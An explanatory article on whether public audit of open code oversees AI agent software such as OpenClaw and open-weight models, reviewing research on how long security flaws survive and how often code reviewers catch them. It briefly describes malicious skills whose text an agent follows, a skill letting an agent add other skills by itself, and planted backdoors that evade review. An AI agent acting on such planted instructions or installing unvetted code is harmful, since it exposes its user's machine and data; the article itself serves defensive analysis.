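# Public audit as oversight of AI agent software and open-weight models

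## What does public audit of agent software involve?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands, sending messages or making purchases. Developers publish a good deal of this software, and many also publish the models, so anyone can download and examine both. Public audit is the examination of this software and these models by people outside the organisation that made them. Advocates of open development often present it as a form of oversight, arguing that flaws and hidden misbehaviour cannot last long when anyone can look for them. Programmers have debated this argument since the 1990s, and most of the concepts used to discuss public audit come from that debate.

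### The parts of one agent

One example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that went viral in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to its README, a non-profit foundation develops it in the open under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the code. An auditor would want to see the harness, the plugins and the model, which are open to very different degrees.

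The agent harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. According to ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, OpenClaw's harness assembles a context from the conversation and stored memory, passes it to the model, executes the tool calls that the model returns, and saves the result. The foundation publishes all of this code and the history of its changes. There is a lot to read, since Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 16,832 commits (recorded changes) in May 2026 alone, more than 500 a day. Each user's configuration, including the permissions they have granted, stays private, as does whatever the agent has done on their machine. Most people install a ready-made package, and Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, concede that nothing directly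 guarantees that the program on a computer matches the source code that someone evaluated.

Here, a plugin is any third-party add-on that extends an agent, including skills. OpenClaw's *Works with everything* uses the word more narrowly and lists skills separately, but auditors face the same problem with both, because a stranger's work runs inside a trusted agent. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. Its core is a text file named SKILL.md. Xiong and Zhang stress that a skill may contain little or no executable code and still have real effects, because the agent follows the text. Reviewers must therefore judge English prose as well as programs. Authors share skills through ClawHub, a public registry where anyone can read them. The registry's other records are less dependable. Its public change history and the text of its user comments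 both went offline during Xiong and Zhang's research.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some of these servers run on the user's machine, from packages whose source may be public. Others run on a company's computers, where the user can see the list of tools and the answers they return but not the code behind them.

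OpenClaw does not include a model, so the user connects a hosted one, such as Anthropic's Claude, or runs one locally. A local model is normally open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, but usually not its training data or full training code. Many versions of Qwen, Kimi and GLM, Chinese model families that OpenClaw supports, are open-weight. Anyone who downloads such a model can run, test and retrain it. But its parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and the developer keeps most of the evidence about how they were produced. Outsiders have even less to examine when the model is hosted. People may still call OpenClaw with a hosted model an open-source agent, although only the harness is open and the model is closed.

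### Auditability and oversight

Public auditability means that anyone can inspect a published artefact, whether or not anyone does. Oversight means that someone actually inspects it, finds problems and can get them corrected. A licence and a public repository are enough for auditability, but oversight also needs people with time and skill, and an owner who responds to them.

For agents already in use, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, a property of a system, from auditing, the work of reconstructing what the system did, and accountability, the ability to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditability in this sense depends on trustworthy records of an agent's actions, which source code cannot supply. The paper notes that before deployment, people can inspect code and configuration but not how the agent behaves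 in use. Even a perfect reading of OpenClaw's repository would not show what a particular copy did with its owner's email.

For flaws in the published artefact itself, five steps connect the possibility of inspection to a safer user:

1. A competent person looks at the relevant part.
2. That person notices the flaw.
3. They report it to someone who can act.
4. The owner fixes it.
5. Users install the fix.

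Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The chance that a flaw makes it through all five is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Making any one step certain raises this only to about 6%. The overall chance can never be higher than that of the least likely step. If four steps each have a 90% chance and one has a 10% chance, for example, the overall chance is under 7%.

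The first step is easily skipped with plugins. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* advises users to enable only skills they trust, such as ones the community has vetted. Yet of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang found listed on ClawHub in June 2026, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and a star doesn't prove that anyone read the skill. Careful readers may leave neither, so users can't tell a skill that experts have read from one that nobody has opened. Sometimes even the user doesn't look at a skill before the agent adds it. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of agent testing, the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an agent browse for other skills and add them by itself.

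The later steps are slow even in projects that get a lot of attention. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) follow bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from discovery to deployment. They find that only discovery is fully automated in production, while repair, checking and distribution still depend on human judgement. Fixing a bug can therefore take the software's owner a good deal of work, and the first fix sometimes fails. Of the fixes for 6,946 bugs in their data, at least 4.1% repaired an earlier fix in the same data.

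### Enough eyeballs

The classic argument for trusting public code comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which discusses Linux and his own mail program, he held that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He also gave a longer, more careful version, in which enough testers and co-developers mean that somebody will characterise almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone.

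The reasoning behind the slogan is more convincing than the slogan itself. Each new user stresses the program differently and brings different tools to the diagnosis, so a bug that is hard for its author to diagnose may be easy for somebody else. Debuggers also need little coordination, so a project can add them without much extra work. Raymond records Torvalds's objection that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge".

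Much of this concerns people who run software and report what breaks. On Microsoft's security blog, an employee replied in 2006 that Raymond's rule does not mention reading code, and that a company with enough testers and developers could satisfy it equally well. He added that being able to inspect code does not mean anyone has inspected it. The difference between running code and reading it matters a great deal for security, because users notice crashes but may never be affected by a hole that an attacker could use. For this reason, Jeff Atwood separates "usage eyeballs" from "development eyeballs" in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. He argues that users can stumble on important flaws, but that finding the worst ones takes knowledge of how the code works.

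With the invented numbers, adding reviewers could raise the chance that a user is protected to 25% at most, because the fix and its installation each still have a one-in-two chance. If each person has a one-in-eight chance of looking, noticing and reporting the flaw, ten people working independently raise the chance of at least one report from one in eight to about 74%. The chance that a user is protected is then about 18%.

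Ten reviewers also rarely find as many bugs as ten independent ones would. Robert Glass, in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), classed Raymond's law as a fallacy partly for this reason. Citing research on reviewing, he argued that the useful number of reviewers is between two and four, and that each one added after that finds far fewer bugs. He did not conclude that closed code is better. Petersen points out in *Book Reviews Section* that Glass's complaint was that nobody had produced evidence for the law. Amit and Feitelson (2020) have since provided some. They compared popular and less popular projects from the same organisations and found that bug fixes made up a larger share of changes in the popular ones, by 27% in Google's case. This fits Raymond's account, but it concerns bugs in general and is little evidence about the rarer skill of finding security flaws.

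John Viega's objection is more troubling because he offered his own program as the evidence. In *The Myth of Open Source Security* (Datamation, 2000), he described Mailman, open-source software for running mailing lists. For three years, code he had written before he knew much about security contained glaring holes that could let an attacker into the computer running it. Anyone with a little knowledge and a text-search command could have found them in seconds. People installed the program thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes, and Viega noticed them himself. The repair took many months because the team had more pressing concerns than security, and Red Hat was still shipping the old version with a commercial edition of Linux until the week he wrote. Viega thought each user had assumed that somebody else had audited the code. If he is right, a large audience can make each member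 less likely to examine it.

The best-known failure came in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read data from the memory of supposedly secure web servers. The flaw had been in public code for two years. Jim Zemlin, executive director of the Linux Foundation, said in a speech about that year's failures that "in these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Kerner, 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*). He was making a case for organised effort, and argued that openness allows a collective response to a collective problem. Meshed Insights' *heartbleed and lessons learned* (2014) similarly argues that Raymond's idea survives, provided that people are looking and understand what they see. That seems right, but it means the idea gives no assurance about a project where nobody knows whether enough competent people are looking.

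### The case for openness

None of these critics favoured secrecy, and the defenders' best case does not depend on Raymond's law. Hoepman and Jacobs accept that opening the source of an existing system makes attacks more likely at first, because it exposes existing bugs, and that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone qualified will read it. But they argue that closed code only looks safer, because attackers can find flaws in it with debuggers and disassemblers, and source code can leak. Users of closed code cannot judge the real danger and must wait for the producer to release a fix, which may never come if the company has folded or dropped the product.

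With open code, outsiders can verify a developer's claims. A hospital that wants to know whether an agent sends its files elsewhere can hire its own auditor, or two who do not know each other, instead of relying on the vendor's word. It can also remove parts it does not need, add its own protections, or fork the project (copy it and develop it separately) to fix a flaw that the owner denies or ignores. Of the five steps, a user fixing their own copy needs only to look, notice and fix, without reporting the flaw or getting permission. On the invented numbers, this raises the chance of success from one in thirty-two to one in eight, but the fix protects only that user until others adopt it.

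These are real advantages over closed software, and a determined or wealthy user can benefit from them even without a crowd of reviewers. They do much less for somebody who installs an assistant but can neither read the code nor afford to pay someone who can. In *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, an open-source advocate prefers open code for all security software but calls the belief that review will remove every bug a dangerous myth, because too few reviewers are experts.

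### Accidents, planted flaws and design choices

How well the five steps work depends on the kind of flaw there is to find. Mailman's security holes were accidents that its author wanted to fix, and once he knew about them, the only remaining obstacles were time and priorities.

Someone who plants a flaw tries to keep it hidden. Hoepman and Jacobs recount that in November 2003, Linux kernel developers discovered a backdoor (hidden behaviour added on purpose and activated by a chosen trigger) in what looked like a harmless error check. That discovery counts in favour of public review, but Viega warned that skilfully planted flaws resemble ordinary bugs, so the ones that reviewers catch may be the clumsy ones. Reporting can also fail, because the owner of a malicious plugin is very unlikely to fix it. ClawDocs' *core concepts*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, warns that people have published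 malicious skills on ClawHub and tells users to read a skill before installing it. This advice leaves the first two steps to the user, who is the person least likely to be competent at them.

Some findings are design choices that weaken a user's control over an agent, which the owner made deliberately and may defend. OpenClaw's tools run directly on the user's computer in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and handle reports about the software, also assume that each installation has one trusted operator, and they treat anyone who can edit the configuration as trusted. Auditors can find these choices in OpenClaw's security documentation, whose index includes entries for "Not vulnerabilities by design" and "Common findings closed as no-action".

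People disagree about whether these choices are defects. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, collects assessments from several security companies and concludes that OpenClaw's security problems are structural. The assessments include Microsoft's advice to keep the agent away from one's main accounts and run it on a dedicated virtual machine. The OpenClaw project answers in a blog post that a powerful assistant need not be "blind, unbounded, or impossible to audit", and that it is working on tighter boundaries. An assistant without access to anything is not much use, so some of this is a trade-off that users might knowingly accept. Public audit can do little about such a trade-off, because when a reviewer reports it, the owner can truthfully reply that the software works as intended. Those who still object can change the settings, fork the project or try to persuade the maintainers.

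### How reports become public

There is an established process for telling users about a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's owner privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days, so that users have a chance to protect themselves before attackers learn of the flaw. The project then issues a security advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability and usually points to the fixed version. Many vulnerabilities also receive a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which companies can use to check the software they run. OpenClaw's maintainers ask for reports through a file named SECURITY.md in the project's repository.

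Advisories and CVE records are the most convenient evidence that public audit has found flaws, but they are easy to misread. The number of records depends on both how many flaws the code has and how closely people examine it, so a project with none may simply be unexamined. An advisory also dates from when the flaw was reported and fixed, which may be a week or ten years after it entered the code. Researchers have to trace the project's history back to the change that introduced the flaw to find out how long it was there.

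## How long do security flaws stay in public code before they are found?

Security flaws found in public code have usually been there for years. Researchers call this period the vulnerability's lifetime, and measure it from the code change that introduced the flaw to the change that fixed it. The lifetime includes the time taken to repair the flaw, but most of it is normally the wait for discovery. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 94 flaws that took more than a year to reach the public catalogue. Even for these flaws, developers needed a median of only nine days to produce a fix.

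### Dating a flaw from a project's history

A project's records show when a flaw was fixed, but not when it was introduced. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated when flaws were introduced in 11 open-source C and C++ projects. They found 11,959 CVE records for these projects, linked 5,914 of them to the changes that fixed the flaws, and obtained a usable lifetime for 5,436.

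The researchers estimated when each flaw was introduced by working backwards from its fix. Programmers keep code in version-control systems such as Git, which can show the last change to any line. The researchers looked up that change for each line the fix deleted and for the lines around any code it added, ignoring comments, tests and blank lines. A fix usually leads back to several earlier changes, so they averaged the dates, giving more weight to changes that came up more often. If three lines lead to a change in January 2012 and one to a change in January 2016, the estimate is January 2013.

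For any single flaw, this estimate is a guess and can be far off. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced, about three-quarters of them in the Linux kernel. On average it overestimated lifetimes by 117 days, against a true mean of 1,248 days. The errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so an individual estimate can easily be wrong by two years or more. The errors mostly cancel out in a large group. The researchers put the margin of error at about 395 days for an average over 20 flaws and 176 days for an average over 100, and they reported no average for fewer than 20.

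### Four years on average

The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, just under three. If the 117-day error applied to all the flaws without a known origin, the true mean would be about 1,400 days, a change much smaller than the differences between projects.

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
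| Chromium | Browser, the basis of Google Chrome | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video tools | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| Qemu | Machine emulator | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | Network analyser | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| Postgres | Database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
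| PHP | Programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump | Network analyser | 3,169 | 3,236 |

Chromium, Firefox and Linux supply 77% of the records with a known fix, so the overall mean mostly reflects those three projects. Weighting all 11 projects equally gives a mean of 1,943 days. Heartbleed was found after two years in OpenSSL, sooner than is typical for flaws in that library.

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, the same pattern as radioactive decay. Under this distribution, the share of flaws still in the code after t days is e^(−t/1,501). After one year, this is e^(−365/1,501), or 0.78, so 22% of the flaws are gone. By the same calculation, 39% are gone within two years and 70% within five, while about 9% last longer than ten. The curve stays within 2.5 percentage points of the real data at every tenth of the sample, but it fits poorly beyond about 5,000 days.

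On an exponential curve, the same share of the remaining flaws disappears each year. Of the flaws still present after five years, 22% disappear in the sixth year, the same share as in the first. There is no sign here that reviewers clear out the easy flaws early and leave the harder ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that people find the flaws in a project in more or less random order.

### Why a young harness is different

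These percentages do not transfer directly to an agent harness that is a few months old. The sample consists of mature C and C++ code, in which memory errors are common. Many harness developers work in TypeScript or Python, which prevent most memory errors but not mistakes about permissions or untrusted input. The sample also includes only projects with at least 100 CVE records, which means many people had examined the software. Flaws could last longer in a harness that fewer people examine. However, the data end in 2020, well before the 2026 rise in reports of old bugs, and discovery may now be faster.

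A deeper problem is that the sample includes only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed. The 22% is a share of those flaws, and the total number of flaws is unknown. If a program had 1,000 flaws and people only ever found and fixed 400 of them, they would fix about 86 in the first year, or 9% of the total.

A young project's own record can mislead in the opposite direction, because no flaw found in a six-month-old program can have lasted more than six months. Suppose that every flaw in a harness was there from the first day and that discovery followed the curve above exactly. After 180 days, people would have found 11% of the flaws, and those would have lasted 88 days on average. The maintainers could truthfully report that average while the other 89% of the flaws were still in the code.

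### Other ways of counting

Other researchers have measured shorter lifetimes, largely because they date a flaw's origin later. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson studied 3,094 CVE records in 682 open-source projects and deliberately chose a method that gives low estimates. They dated each flaw from the most recent earlier edit to any line that the fix changed or deleted, so a harmless edit a week before the fix can make a ten-year-old flaw look a week old. Even on this measure, a third of the flaws had lasted more than three years, and in half of the projects the median lifetime was over 438 days. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the same approach on flaws whose origins they knew, it underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average.

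Li and Paxson also found practically no correlation between a flaw's severity and its lifetime, but they found large differences between types of flaw. The median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 781 days for buffer overflows, a kind of memory error. This would be encouraging for harnesses if it held within a single project, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types when they looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately. They think the apparent effect of type arises because some types are common in projects where all flaws are short-lived.

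In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues found a median lifetime of 511 days and a mean of 948 for 3,645 flaws in about 1,100 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of these flaws, 61% resulted from more than one change to the code, and in those cases the first and last contributing changes were more than four years apart on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a flaw's lifetime from the first of these changes, whereas Iannone and colleagues measure it from the last, when the flaw is complete. The later date is arguably the better guide to danger, because an attacker cannot exploit an incomplete flaw. But it depends on identifying the right changes, and only 68% of those in a sample were confirmed when the researchers checked by hand.

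In the same study, developers changed the affected files a median of nine times between the completion of a flaw and its repair, so people repeatedly worked in files that contained flaws and missed them. One file in CivetWeb, a small web server, was changed 1,692 times before somebody removed the flaw by altering two comparisons.

If Raymond was right about eyeballs, flaws should have shorter lifetimes in popular projects. Iannone and colleagues found a correlation between a flaw's lifetime and its project's stars on GitHub, but thought it too weak to support any conclusion. In *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) examined packages (ready-made pieces of code that other programs use) in eight public registries, and found that more contributors did not mean shorter lifetimes. These results suggest that a large following is a poor guide to how quickly flaws will be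 found. They do not refute Raymond, because neither stars nor contributors measure how many people read code for security.

### Why the flaws are getting older

In data from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the average age of flaws when developers fixed them rose by about 43 days a year. The increase is clear in Linux, Chromium and Apache httpd and less certain in four other projects, while the remaining four show no trend.

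The rising average age of the flaws fixed each year may be good news. If developers introduce fewer flaws than they fix, most of the remaining flaws are old, and the average age rises as developers work through the backlog. A Linux developer gave this explanation in 2010, saying that new analysis tools were finding very old flaws. A pessimistic explanation is that developers add flaws at least as fast as they remove them, and the flaws they fix are older only because the code is older.

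Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to decide between these readings by looking at the distribution of flaw lifetimes. They argued that if new flaws were becoming scarce, the distribution should gradually lose its exponential shape. It kept that shape through 2020 and changed only in that lifetimes grew longer, so they judged the pessimistic reading more likely. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can count how many flaws are added to the code.

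The researchers also found that flawed code was younger on average than the code as a whole in the four projects where they compared the two, and that the gap was widening in Chromium. This is more hopeful, because it suggests that old parts of a program may mature until few flaws are left in them. It is also possible that nobody is looking for flaws in the old code. The researchers doubted this, but the lifetimes of flaws alone cannot rule it out.

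Researchers expected fuzzing to shorten the lifetimes of security flaws. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and it became common in open-source projects around 2016. It should first raise the average lifetime by exposing many very old flaws, then lower it by catching new ones soon after they are introduced. Because fuzzing is particularly good at finding memory errors, the researchers compared the lifetimes of memory-related flaws in Linux with those of other flaws. From 2011 to 2020, the lifetimes of the two groups did not differ significantly, and the expected rise and fall did not appear.

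This may be partly because fuzzing a complicated program is never finished. A researcher reported batches of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Two of the five longest-lived flaws among the known cases were in USB drivers, and a fuzzer found them after about 13 years. The benefits of fuzzing may also be missing from the data. One Linux fuzzer had led to more than 3,000 fixes, but most of those bugs never received a CVE record, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. Fuzzing could be keeping many flaws from reaching users without shortening the lifetimes of those that do.

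### Can audits use up the flaws?

If a program has a limited number of flaws, each one that an auditor finds leaves fewer for attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, from the mid-2000s, Rescorla questioned whether this happens in practice. Publishing a flaw with its fix also informs attackers, who can exploit it against the many users who are slow to install the fix. If the finder doesn't disclose the flaw, there may be no attacks. But an attacker may find it independently and exploit it in secret, and public attacks still follow once the flaw becomes known.

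Let p be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv the cost of the secret attacks and C_pub the cost of the public ones. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub. If the secret attacks cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p has to be more than 80%.

Rescorla linked the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw as an auditor to the total number of flaws in a program. If people find most of a program's flaws during its life, an attacker could well find any particular one, and the rate of discovery should fall as the flaws run out. If the rate stays level, the supply of flaws is effectively endless, and an attacker is unlikely to find the one the auditor found. Rescorla examined records of discoveries in several products, including the closed systems Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and could not exclude a constant rate over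 long periods. This is weaker than showing that the rate is constant, because a slow decline is hard to detect in a few years of noisy data.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, looked for such a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. Their data covered seven and a half years, from 1998 to 2005. By the end, 61% of its lines were unchanged from the first version they studied, and 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these original flaws were becoming less frequent, but the decline was slow. Ozment had predicted a faster one in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and afterwards added a note that depletion begins later and proceeds more slowly. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's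 Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both become less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

All of this evidence is hard to interpret because reports can become rarer when there are fewer flaws or when fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and in Tomcat, a server program, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This would be expected if effort determined the rate of fixes, but a wave of reports could also draw in more people to deal with them.

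Rescorla's doubts and the OpenBSD result are compatible. The decline in OpenBSD was in code that nobody had changed for years, where the number of flaws can only fall. New code adds flaws, but often seems to have few at first because few people have had time to examine it. Ozment and Schechter counted between 0 and 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of new or altered code in each OpenBSD version, and expected the figures to rise as more reports came in. OpenClaw's code changes hundreds of times a day, so an audit of it is partly out of date before it is finished. Auditing such a project can still remove serious flaws, but it would have to be continuous to have much chance of substantially reducing their total number.

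### The packages behind open language models

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the public code repositories of 52 open language models. They listed the 482 Python packages that the code uses and collected 890 known flaws in those packages. Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, or 4.7 years. They compared this with a median of 39 months for Python packages in general, from an earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues, and suggested that packages in the language-model ecosystem might receive less scrutiny.

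The comparison is too weak to support that explanation. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the flaws. TensorFlow is a machine-learning framework, but Django is for building websites and Ansible is for managing servers. All three are also part of the wider Python ecosystem, so the comparison is largely between a few well-known packages and a broader collection that includes them.

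The two datasets also cover different periods. The earlier one ends in 2020, and lifetimes have risen since. Akhavani and colleagues found that the average across their eight registries rose 85% between 2017 and 2024, from 1,056 to 1,956 days. The gap between 39 and 56.2 months is only 44%, so the later cut-off date could explain all of it. The registry figures cannot be used to correct the comparison exactly, because they are means rather than medians and measure time to the fix rather than to disclosure.

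The 39-month and 56.2-month figures probably both overstate how long the flaws were in the code. They run from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure, and Liu and colleagues report that developers had already fixed 69% of the flaws before disclosure. In the sample of slow cases that Sridharkumar and colleagues examined, the median time to disclosure was 619 days, while the median time to a fix was nine days. The starting date may also be too early. If a database lists every version before the fix as affected, without anyone having checked the early ones, the measured period starts at the package's first release.

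Even so, flaws in these packages evidently go unnoticed for years, as in other public code, and the people who publish models often rely on versions with known flaws. Of the 33 repositories that specified which package versions to use, 25 let users install at least one version with a flaw that outsiders had already found and reported.

### Open code against closed code

No study described here shows whether flaws last longer in open or closed code. Dating a flaw from its project's history requires access to that history, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Li and Paxson warn that their results may not apply to closed software. Counts of CVE records are no substitute, partly because they depend on what the owner chooses to publish. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, fixing a flaw without ever disclosing it is more common in proprietary software.

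In Rescorla's paper, discoveries in Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris tailed off much more slowly than in an earlier study of Linux and BSD, two families of open operating systems, where bugs lasted 1.8 years on average. Openness may not explain the difference, because the earlier study counted bugs of every kind, and security flaws are probably harder to find than most. Rescorla says the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

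Differences among open projects are another reason for caution. Flaws last four times as long in Tcpdump as in Chromium, though anyone can read the code of both. This is partly because of the age of the code, since a young program cannot contain old flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore advise against comparing raw lifetimes between projects, and propose comparing the age of the flaws with the age of the surrounding code. A fair test of openness would apply that measure to open and closed programs that have similar purposes and are searched with similar effort. Vendors would need to let researchers see their change histories.

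Researchers could roughly estimate how long flaws last in closed products without the vendors' help by dating each flaw from the first affected release, as Liu and colleagues did for packages. Vendors of closed products also publish lists of affected versions, but they often leave out versions they no longer support, which would make old flaws look younger than they are. With open code, anyone who doubts a flaw's estimated lifetime can check it against the project's history.

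## Do reviewers notice security flaws, including planted ones?

Reviewers often miss security flaws, especially ones that don't match a familiar pattern, and they find many more when asked to look for them. Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. Code reviewers are expected to read the change and can question its author, so they probably notice more than a stranger browsing the published code would.

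### What reviewers find in experiments

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. The participants did not know the study was about security. One version of the change was open to SQL injection because it put user input straight into a database query. The other let employees buy extra holiday days without checking that the number was positive, so anyone who entered a negative number would be paid instead of charged.

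Both flaws occur because the program uses what the user enters without checking it. Yet 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, a textbook attack, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Inattention doesn't fully explain the second result, because 56% of those 66 reviewers found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also put in the code.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number, but 60 of the 146 never found their flaw. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A missing permission check in an agent harness is probably more like the unchecked number than the SQL injection, because reviewers have to work out for themselves how somebody could abuse it.

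In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether instructions help reviewers notice security flaws. They gave 150 people a 160-line code change with two flaws. It could write users' private data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions. The other three were asked to look for security problems. Of these, one also received a general 22-item checklist, and another received a seven-item checklist tailored to the change.

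| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the error-log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper concludes that reviewers who were asked to look for security problems were eight times more likely to detect a flaw. This figure compares odds, meaning flaws found divided by flaws missed. The uninstructed group made 12% of the possible detections and the other groups made 54%, a rate about 4.5 times as high.

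The checklists made no significant difference, although groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Several participants said they lacked the knowledge to use the checklists. One noticed that the code used MD5, an insecure hash function, but judged it a good choice.

Ordinary reviewers probably resemble the uninstructed group. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. When asked what they look for in a review, only nine mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

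These detection rates give a rough idea of how many reviewers a project needs. If reviewers work independently, a project needs three of them for a 95% chance that at least one notices the SQL injection, and 13 for the same chance of catching the unchecked number. Four reviewers, the most that Glass thought useful, would all miss the unchecked number about 39% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching the error-log flaw, a project would need about 98 reviewers who hadn't been asked to look for security problems, or five who had. The figure of 98 is very rough because only one uninstructed reviewer found the flaw. Real projects would probably need more reviewers than these estimates, because their reviewers share training and can see one another's approvals.

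Finding every flaw takes even more reviewers. In an earlier experiment, developers reviewed a web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. If each reviewer had a one-in-three chance of noticing each flaw, three independent reviewers would together find all seven only 9% of the time, while ten would find them all 88% of the time.

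People may be more careful with their own project's code than with a stranger's code in an online experiment. But the changes in the experiment were short and self-contained, while real changes are often long and dependent on other code.

### What reviewers catch and miss in real projects

Records from real projects show that reviewers stop some vulnerabilities. Bosu, Carver and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, analysed 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. Nobody knows how many other vulnerable changes passed unnoticed, so this figure is not a detection rate. Changes by less experienced contributors were between 1.8 and 24 times more likely to be vulnerable, but experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes, so a project that closely examined only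 newcomers' work would miss most of them.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 code reviews in which reviewers caught a security flaw with 374 in which they missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. How often reviewers caught a flaw varied greatly with its type.

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
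|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Conflict between operations running at the same time | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong party | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

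These shares are not detection rates either. The researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments for security-related words, and took the missed ones from a list of bugs that people later fixed. Flaws that nobody has found appear in neither group, and the search words may favour some types of flaw. Still, the differences are probably too large for the method alone to explain.

The researchers' explanation is that reviewers catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines, and miss those that require them to run the code or understand a larger part of the program. This is a problem for agent harnesses, because the languages they are usually written in do not prevent mistakes about permissions or untrusted input, which were among the flaws that Chromium OS reviewers most often missed. A harness may have fewer vulnerabilities than an old C program, but a larger share of them may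 be hard to see in review.

Reviewers of Chromium OS were also more likely to miss a flaw when the change affected many directories. They did better with files they had often reviewed and with changes meant to fix a bug. But people who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch flaws. The researchers suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or that security takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach.

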